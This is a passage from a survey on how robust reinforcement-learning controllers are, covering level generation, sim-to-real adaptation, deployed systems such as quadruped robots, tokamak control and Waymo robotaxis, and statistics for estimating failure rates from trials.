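PAIRED trains three networks: a policy, a rival policy and a generator that builds levels. The generator is rewarded for the policy's regret, estimated as the rival's return minus the policy's, so it learns to build mazes that the rival can solve but the policy can't. An ordinary adversary is rewarded whenever the policy fails, so it could simply build a sealed maze that no policy can solve. If all three networks reach an equilibrium, the policy minimises its maximum regret over the levels that the generator can build. In practice, training may not reach an equilibrium, and the regret estimate is wrong whenever the rival also fails at a solvable level. In the experiments, PAIRED's policies did better in unfamiliar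 mazes than policies trained on random mazes or against an ordinary adversary.

Later methods dropped the trained generator. Prioritized Level Replay, for example, generates levels at random and more often replays those where the policy's predictions of its own reward were most wrong. Its successor ACCEL also makes small edits to these levels, so they gradually become more complex.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the scores used by such methods measure regret. They found that the scores tracked the policy's success rate instead, so the policy spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered. A simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level, worked better in several tasks with a clear success or failure. This score is 0.25 for a level the policy solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10 per cent of the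 time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising at the right difficulty, even without an accurate estimate of regret.

### Inferring the conditions during use

A policy that knows the floor is slippery can walk carefully there and quickly elsewhere, which avoids much of the cost of caution. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained a four-legged robot to do this in three stages:

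1. In simulation, a teacher network receives the true values of properties such as friction, payload and motor strength. It compresses them into eight numbers and passes these to the walking policy. Reinforcement learning trains the two together.
2. A student network learns to predict the same eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions.
3. On the real robot, where the true values are unknown, the student replaces the teacher.

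In simulation, under conditions that varied slightly more than in training, the robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs with the student's estimates and 76.2 per cent with the true values. A single policy trained on the same random conditions, but without adaptation, succeeded in 62.4 per cent. Estimating friction, payload and the other properties individually gave a success rate of 56.5 per cent. The policy does not need to solve this harder problem, because different combinations of properties can require the same response.

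Peng and colleagues' robot arm adapts without a separate student network. Its policy is a recurrent network with a memory that summarises past states and actions, so it can learn for itself what to infer from them. During training, a second network that predicts future reward receives the simulator's true properties, but the policy does not.

Ferede and colleagues gave their drone policies past actions, past states or even the true physical properties, but none of these clearly increased the reward. They call the result unexpected and suggest that longer training or different settings might change it.

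Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* that explicit adaptation may be unnecessary if training is varied enough. They wanted to train driving policies in a detailed simulator, but it ran at only about two steps per second. So they recorded eight hours of human driving in the simulator and trained networks on the recordings to imitate its physics. Policies could train in these networks at about 6,000 steps per second.

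The researchers then returned the policies to the original simulator and tested them on a 2.8-kilometre racetrack with seven patches of ice. The table shows how far the car got before it lost control, averaged over ten runs.

| Copy of the physics | Trained on asphalt only | Trained on asphalt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics equations with learned corrections | 40% of the track | 83% |
| Transformer network | 19% | 59% |

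The policies had no memory, but the current state included the car's sideways speed and rate of turn, which change as soon as the tyres lose grip. A policy could therefore respond to a skid without first identifying ice. Telling the policies which surface they were on made them worse, and with the better copy the distance fell from 83 to 29 per cent of the track. Gu and colleagues suggest that the label led the policy to rely on the copy's imperfect version of ice, whereas a policy without the label had to respond to how the car was moving.

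The study did not test a policy with memory under the same training, so its results do not rule out a benefit from memory. The value of memory probably depends on how quickly a condition affects the current state. Ice immediately affects a car's sideways speed, but friction has no visible effect on a puck at rest, so the arm's policy needs a memory of how far the puck slid after the last push.

The benefit of training on ice also varied between tests. In turning manoeuvres on ice, this training raised the success rate only from 27.5 to 39 per cent in the learned transformer copy and from 18 to 19.5 per cent in the learned physics-based copy.

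A more accurate copy of the simulator did not always produce a better policy. On dry asphalt, the transformer's predictions of the car's position one second ahead were off by 21 centimetres on average, compared with 33 for the physics equations. But in the original simulator, policies trained in the transformer steered more than four times as jerkily as those trained in the equations, possibly because they had learned to exploit small errors in the copy.

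### Coverage of states

The starting positions in training can matter as much as the physics. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) took π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the LIBERO tests, before it had any training on those tasks, and gave it one demonstration of each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. Behavioural cloning from these demonstrations produced a policy that usually approached the right objects but succeeded only 33.5 per cent of the time.

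The researchers then froze this policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that revises each action chunk before the robot executes it. Because successes were rare at first, the algorithm sampled them more often than failures. The average success rate rose to 91.2 per cent.

With objects in their usual places, the refined policy did about as well as a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. In three tasks, the researchers then moved the objects by up to 10 centimetres and turned them slightly. They also continued training the refined policy on two of the tasks with objects moved by up to 5, then 10, then 20 centimetres. They increased the distance once the policy succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

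| Task, objects moved up to 10 cm | One demonstration, then practice in usual positions | The same, then practice with moved objects | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and sauce into basket | 14.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| Two coffee pots onto stove | 22.7% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Bowl into drawer | 70.0% | Not tried | 45.3% |

Across the first two tasks, the refined policy averaged 18.3 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for the policy with 50 demonstrations. The refined policy did better on the bowl task, but across all three tasks it averaged 35.6 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for the policy with 50 demonstrations. More demonstrations therefore usually helped.

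To check whether the small network was too limited to generalise, Kowshik and colleagues also trained the full model on 50 recorded successful runs of the refined policy. The full model did even worse when objects were moved, which suggests that the data was the problem. The 50 human demonstrations covered a wider range of states than the robot's own successes, most of which stayed close to the single original demonstration.

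Practice with moved objects raised the average on the first two tasks from 18.3 to 52 per cent without any new demonstrations. But the practice included displacements of 10 centimetres, so these were no longer outside the training range.

### Combining simulated and real training

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, used a simulator to provide practice that would be slow and expensive on a real robot. Their method first trains a policy on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. It then continues with reinforcement learning in simulation while still penalising the policy for departing from the real demonstrations:

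total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations

The number β sets how closely the policy must keep to the real data. Over four tasks on a real arm, π0.5 averaged 26.7 per cent after training on real demonstrations alone, 45.9 per cent after imitating both kinds of demonstration, and 66.1 per cent with the full method. The next table compares ways of training the same model to pick up an object and place it in a bowl.

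| Training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 6.3% |
| Simulation only, with many random table and background textures | 10.9% |
| Real demonstrations only | 71.9% |
| Real demonstrations plus copies with altered appearance | 67.2% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% |
| Full method | 81.3% |

Varying the appearance of the simulated scene was a poor substitute for real data, but this tested only visual randomisation because the simulated physics stayed the same. The advantage of the full method over real demonstrations alone could be due to chance, because each figure comes from one trained policy and most come from 64 trials.

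The evidence is stronger for opening a drawer. π0.5 succeeded 10 per cent of the time after imitating real and simulated demonstrations, and 65 per cent with the full method. To test whether better simulated demonstrations would be enough, the researchers generated them with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating these raised success only to 20 per cent, so π0.5 seems to have benefited from practising and correcting its own actions.

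### A simple rule as a baseline

A learned policy may beat other learned policies and still be worse than a simple rule. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated data centre, where a controller chooses how many copies of a program to run as the number of requests changes. Running too few copies slows responses, and running too many wastes money.

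The rule comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of computers. It aims to keep the processors 70 per cent busy:

new number of copies = current number × (processor use / 70), rounded up

For example, if two copies are 75 per cent busy, the formula gives 2.14, so the controller runs three copies. The researchers trained six reinforcement-learning algorithms on traffic that drifted at random, then tested them on that pattern and five others. The table compares the rule with two of the better algorithms. Violations are moments when responses were too slow or too many requests failed, and extra cost is measured relative to the rule's cost.

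| Traffic | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: soft actor-critic | Extra cost: PPO | Extra cost: soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift, as in training | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Repeated bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |
| Constant, cyclical or steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18–41% | 30–64% |

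The rule was the cheapest controller on every traffic pattern, except for policies that ran far too few copies. Zhang and colleagues note that it cannot overfit to one kind of traffic because it is not trained. The learned policies had a clear advantage with repeated bursts, where they prevented more than half of the violations but cost more. The extra cost could be worthwhile if slow responses drive customers away.

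The comparison is limited because the learning algorithms had only 50,000 training steps and might have improved with more. It also tested the rule with only one target. A target of 50 per cent would keep more copies running and might match the learned policies' violations at a similar cost. The study describes violations as a count of steps in a 240-step test but reports as many as 989 for one algorithm, so the comparisons between controllers are more informative than the absolute numbers.

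### Conditions outside the training range

Ferede and colleagues took policies specialised for one of two drones and tested them on the other in simulation. The drones differ so much that even 30 per cent randomisation around one does not cover the other. These specialised policies crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs, whatever their level of randomisation. The general policy, whose training ranges covered both drones, crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2 per cent on the larger one.

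Kowshik and colleagues' other tests suggest when a policy can go beyond its training. They made several changes that were absent from the refined policy's practice, each in the tasks where it applied:

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 91% | 90% |
| Different colours or textures | 89% | 82% |
| Bowl of a different shape | 99% | 91% |
| Soup and sauce containers of a different shape | 83% | 2% |
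| Two objects exchange places | 89% | 0% |
| Book replaced by another kind of object | 99% | 2% |

The policy could still pick up the new bowl with much the same grip, but the new containers required a different one. The researchers attribute its tolerance of new wording and colours to π0.5's original training on a large, varied collection of data. The model may therefore have already seen similar conditions, even though the practice did not include them.

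In these experiments, varied training helped outside its range mainly when familiar behaviour still worked, perhaps with a small adjustment. The pole policy kept the pole upright at a = 1.9 because a strong correction was still the right response, and the walking robot's student network worked in conditions slightly more extreme than those in training. The experiments provide little evidence that any of the methods produces new behaviour for a condition unlike those in training.

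With both adversarial training and regret-based level design, the designer still has to anticipate which kinds of condition might change. An adversary that can only push a robot's feet will not prepare the robot for a faulty sensor, and a generator that can only place walls cannot build a maze with a slippery floor.

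## Physical trials and deployed systems

Hardware tests include problems that simulators tend to leave out, such as loose batteries, slipping belts and real weather. Most tests have only tens of runs, with disturbances the researchers chose. Companies that use automated controllers in a commercial service collect far more experience, but the controller is only one part of the service.

### Walking robots

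Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues achieved an early success outside the laboratory with *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020). They trained a policy in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The policy relied on sensors in the robot's body and used no cameras. Team CERBERUS used the policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency in which robots explore underground spaces. Operators could steer the robots remotely but could not touch them.

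Two robots took part in four 60-minute missions, and the learned walking policy never failed. It had replaced a controller based on a mathematical model of the robot, but the contest included no matched runs with the old controller, so this result does not show how much the learned policy helped.

A robot without cameras has to touch a step before it can react to it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues therefore gave their learned controller a map of the ground ahead. Snow or tall grass can make such a map wrong, so they included faulty maps in training, and the controller learned to rely on touch when the map was unreliable. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. Team CERBERUS used this controller when it won the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. According to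 *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the controller handled tunnels, urban areas and caves without a supervisor choosing a gait for each.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) described four-legged walking as one of the few areas of robotics where reinforcement learning had produced mature solutions. Many recent trials use two-legged robots, which fall more easily. *ReLoco* (2026), *RPL* (2026) and *ROOF* (2026) tested humanoids, and *Around the World* (2026) tested a 270-gram four-legged robot.

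| Study | Test | Successes | 95% confidence interval | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReLoco* | Disturbances, including kicks, while walking or running | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | None counted |
| *RPL* | 50-metre course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Foot on the edge of a stone or stair; swinging payload |
| *ROOF* | Standing up from under obstacles | 95 of 150 | 55–71% | Often a trapped limb |
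| *Around the World* | Walking again after a drop or throw | 24 of 30 | 63–90% | Included motor shutdown, loose battery and slipped belt |

The perfect score in *ReLoco* depends partly on which attempts count. In four of the 20 trials, the robot fell, got up and carried on. In another attempt, a kick triggered the robot's protection system, which stopped it immediately, and the researchers excluded this attempt. Counting it as a failure gives 20 successes in 21 attempts. All of these trials were on level ground.

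In *RPL*, the robot completed three of five runs with a 2-kilogram payload and three of five without it. This is weak evidence that the payload makes no difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for each success rate is 23 to 88 per cent. The course is demanding, since a single misstep ends a run. If a run takes 100 steps and missteps are independent, a success rate of 60 per cent corresponds to about one misstep in 200 steps.

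*ROOF* is a better test of generalisation because most of the obstacles differed in shape, weight or freedom of movement from the flat plates used in training. The robot stood up in all 20 attempts on clear ground and in 63 per cent of attempts under obstacles. It could push aside a board, a case or a long box and then get up as it had in training. When it lay under a table it could not lift or slide, it could escape by rolling out past the edge. It usually failed when a limb was caught, for example in a ladder under a board.

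The small robot in *Around the World* fell from heights of 20 to 30 centimetres, well within the half-metre range used in training. Several of its failures came from parts breaking or slipping, which a better policy might not have prevented. The researchers also replaced its rounded feet with three shapes absent from training and tested each shape three times on each of four surfaces. The average error in forward speed rose from about 0.06 to 0.09 metres per second. The most slippery surface, a fibreboard with a reported friction coefficient of 0.3, did not produce the largest error for any shape.

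A high success rate may also come from several policies rather than one. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid made ten attempts at each tested combination of terrain and gait, but it used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stand still before switching between them. The results therefore do not show what would happen if the robot reached a staircase with the running policy active.

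### Drones in changing conditions

Wind pushes on a drone in a way that depends on the drone's own movement. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used this fact to prepare a drone for winds stronger than any in its training data. Their controller estimates the force of the wind as a weighted sum:

force = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + …

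Here x describes the drone's motion. A neural network learns the functions φ before the flight, and the controller keeps updating the weights a during the flight. The network trained on 12 minutes of flight data in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In a wind tunnel, the drone then followed a figure-of-eight path in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, with much smaller errors than established adaptive controllers. The controller extrapolated to higher wind speeds, which works only if the same functions still describe the forces. The learned part was a model of the wind inside a conventional feedback controller rather than a complete policy.

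Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, combined a similar model with a learned policy. At each step, their drone does the following:

1. It uses standard equations of flight to predict its next state from its current state and command.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the state it then measures. The difference is the effect of the disturbance.
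3. It adjusts the numbers in its disturbance model to fit that difference better, and gives them to the policy as part of the next observation.

The researchers tested this on a Crazyflie, a drone that weighs about 30 grams. In one test, it flew alternately over open floor and over a box 7 centimetres below it, so the extra lift that drones get near a surface kept switching on and off. In another, the wind varied between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, and in a third, a 6-gram weight hung from the drone. The table gives the average position error in centimetres. The middle column shows the error of the best of four other adaptive controllers in each test.

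| Disturbance | Same policy without adaptation | Best other controller | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift switching on and off | 14.4 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Changing wind | 10.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Hanging weight | 15.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Adaptation more than halved the error in two of the tests but reduced it by only 18 per cent in wind. The wind may have been harder to estimate because it kept changing, whereas a hanging weight pulls down fairly steadily.

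The new method's advantage over other controllers was much smaller on the real drone than in simulation. Compared with the two learned policies among the four other controllers, its error was 60 to 77 per cent lower in simulation but only 6 to 26 per cent lower on the real drone. Zhou and colleagues had made the real drone adapt more slowly so it would not overreact to noisy measurements. They did not test disturbances outside the range their model had covered in training.

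### Drone racing

Racing tests speed and precision more than adaptation. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that uses its own camera and motion sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

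The races tested robustness on a familiar track. Swift's policy had trained for it in simulation, and the human pilots had practised on it for a week. A change in lighting could make Swift fail, because it depended on the surroundings looking much as they had when the researchers collected its data. In a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions, again over a small number of races.

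### Plasma in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped reactor that uses magnets to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Stretching the plasma vertically can improve its performance but also makes its position unstable, like a balanced pole. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator to control the magnets. The policy then ran on a tokamak in Lausanne, where it used 92 measurements to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

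The policy held the plasma in several shapes and, in one experiment, maintained two separate plasmas in the same chamber. A conventional controller started each plasma before handing control to the policy. These demonstrations did not measure how often the policy would fail over many runs.

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a different policy on a tokamak in San Diego. It adjusted the plasma's heating and shape to keep the predicted risk of a tear in the magnetic field below a set limit. The plasma remained stable in the run with the learned policy, but became unstable and collapsed in a comparison run with conventional control and preset targets. One pair of runs shows that the policy can work, but not how reliably it does so.

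### Stratospheric balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing in a useful direction, and wind forecasts were often wrong. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a policy to steer the balloons in a simulator that added random errors to the winds (*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, 2020).

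Over 39 days, balloons flew above the Pacific Ocean with either a learned controller or Loon's existing one. Those with the learned controller spent 79 per cent of the time within 50 kilometres of their target, compared with 72 per cent for the others. Because both groups flew in the same region during the same period, a difference in the weather is unlikely to explain the result. Few deployed systems have undergone such a direct comparison.

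### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have driven far more in ordinary traffic than any robot in a research trial. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Over that period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles there without a human driver, and human drivers covered about 222 billion miles.

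During those years, companies had to report even minor scrapes that a person would not report to the police. IIHS researchers therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or about 1.3 per million miles. This rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo also calculates that its cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. The next table shows how Waymo's rates differed from the human ones in each study.

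| City | IIHS: crashes people would report | Waymo: crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| All cities in the study | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The two studies agree closely on injury crashes overall, but their figures for San Francisco and Austin differ greatly. IIHS had relatively little data for Austin. The studies also count different crashes over different periods. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, which can make a large difference because crash rates are generally higher in denser areas.

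Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Using only reported human crashes would have lowered its overall reduction from 82 per cent to about 74.

The human comparison group includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the result does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, and a taxi cannot always prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

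A crash rate measures the whole service, which includes the driving software, detailed maps, limits on where and when the cars operate, and remote staff who provide guidance when the software requests it. The rate alone cannot show how well a learned policy would drive without the maps, limits and staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to its state regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for an answer.

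The cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes ordinary delays such as heavy traffic, so not every stop was a failure. In an earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day.

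The driving software therefore usually handled a dark traffic light, but the service could not handle so many at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute. They can keep up with 28 a minute, but at 40 a minute the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 18 minutes to reach the staff. A test with one car and one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem.

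Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate completely, because the software determined when a car would ask for help and what it would do while it waited. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

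Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. Cars in a marked region don't have to infer the power cut at each junction, so they need to request confirmation less often.

The delays also affected emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Crash rates would not include these incidents, since a car can block a road without touching another vehicle.

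### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to the report, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

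Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June it began installing new software intended to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when one seemed likely. Freeway driving resumed gradually from 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless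 vehicles over their handling of closed freeway lanes and a separate failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The June update did not prevent every entry, but it may have made them rarer. Finding out would require knowing how many construction zones the cars passed before and after the update. It is also unclear how much of the problem lay in learned parts of the software, because the July recall report treats the automated driving system as a single product.

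### Flooded roads

A car can recognise a hazard and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent solution.

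Floods still disrupted the service later that year. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm on 18 November, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Restricting where a car may drive can prevent dangerous situations without improving how the car behaves in them, and miles driven under the restrictions provide little evidence about how it handles floods.

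### Selective disclosure

Robot developers and robotaxi operators decide much of what outsiders can learn about their systems' failures. For example, Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows video of ten humanoids walking with the same neural network. It describes the policy as robust to pushes and changes in friction but doesn't report how many times the robots were pushed or fell, so readers can't tell how often the policy fails.

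Waymo discloses more than its competitors, and its critics rely partly on its data. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, it claimed that the number of cars stopped in the power cut was confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) also indicates. It released the number of stops three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. At a city hearing in March, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate how large an emergency the service could handle.

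Companies also choose whether to publish their mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used a peer-reviewed method and public crash reports, but took the mileage from Waymo's website. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that people would normally report to the police, but it could not calculate crash rates for these Waymo competitors because neither had published its mileage.

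## Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

A robot that succeeds in all of its 50 trials may still have a true failure rate of 5 per cent. If the trials are independent, a robot with that failure rate has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, chance of succeeding in all 50. Testers can use the trial results to calculate a plausible upper limit on the failure rate, and they can also search for the conditions in which the robot fails.

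### What a perfect record rules out

The usual upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which n successes in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 50, the solution is p = 5.8 per cent. Testers can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher, because a robot with a higher rate would pass all 50 trials less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
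|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n. One failure in 50 trials raises the limit from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent. For 20 trials without a failure, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a slightly higher limit of 16.8 per cent because it uses a two-sided interval, which also allows for errors in the other direction.

The formula assumes independent trials, but robot trials often share an operator or a set-up. Suppose the 50 trials are ten repeats from each of five starting positions. If the position alone decides the outcome, there are only five independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

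The test conditions must also be a random sample of the conditions in use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) accordingly defines its confidence interval for the average result over environments drawn from the distribution of interest. Suppose a robot carries a cup across a dry floor 50 times without a spill, but a fifth of the floors in use are wet. The trials give an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on its failure rate on dry floors, but no bound for wet ones. Its overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.8 × 5.8 + 0.2 × 100, or about 25 per cent.

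### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Other goals require even more driving:

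| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are more than the table requires for injuries. Deaths are much rarer, so this distance is still too short to detect a modest improvement in their rate.

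These distances are sufficient only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers, as Thomas (2016) pointed out in a mailing-list discussion of the report, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later discussion among safety engineers, one engineer objects that nobody would build a car without extensive precautions, so the useful calculation is how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 10. After 50 successes, the probability of the higher failure rate falls to 0.06 per cent. If they had started only 10 per cent sure of the lower rate, the same successes would leave the higher rate with a probability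 of about 5 per cent. The final confidence therefore depends heavily on the initial judgement, and the engineer agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Comparing two policies

Comparing two policies can take more trials than testing one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 trials of each policy, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. Robot experiments often have 10 to 60 trials. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite, ten trials with a success rate near 50 per cent leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points in either direction. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) criticises researchers for publishing large comparisons without confidence intervals or trial counts.

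Researchers could save trials by stopping as soon as one policy is clearly ahead, but checking an ordinary statistical test after every trial raises the risk of declaring a false winner. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that permits early stopping. It divides the acceptable risk of error evenly among the planned trials. With a total risk of 5 per cent and up to 500 trials of each policy, every trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the allowed risk. After each trial, STEP calculates which results are lopsided enough to stop without exceeding the risk allowed so far.

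They tried it on physical robots:

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials per policy that STEP needed |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different VLAs | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

In simulations, STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The carrot comparison was undecided after 100 trials, so one policy may still be better than the other.

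Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial scores, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Their test keeps a running number X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

new X = X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ controls how much each result changes X. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves when the reverse happens. The researchers declare the new policy better if X reaches 20, which takes eight such wins with no losses. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

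In five simulated tasks, using partial scores reduced the total number of trials from 2,000 to 598, while STEP using only success or failure reduced it to 1,280. However, a policy that completes most of every task but finishes none can have a higher partial score than one that sometimes succeeds. Both tests also assume that trials are independent and come from the same distribution of conditions.

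### Falsification

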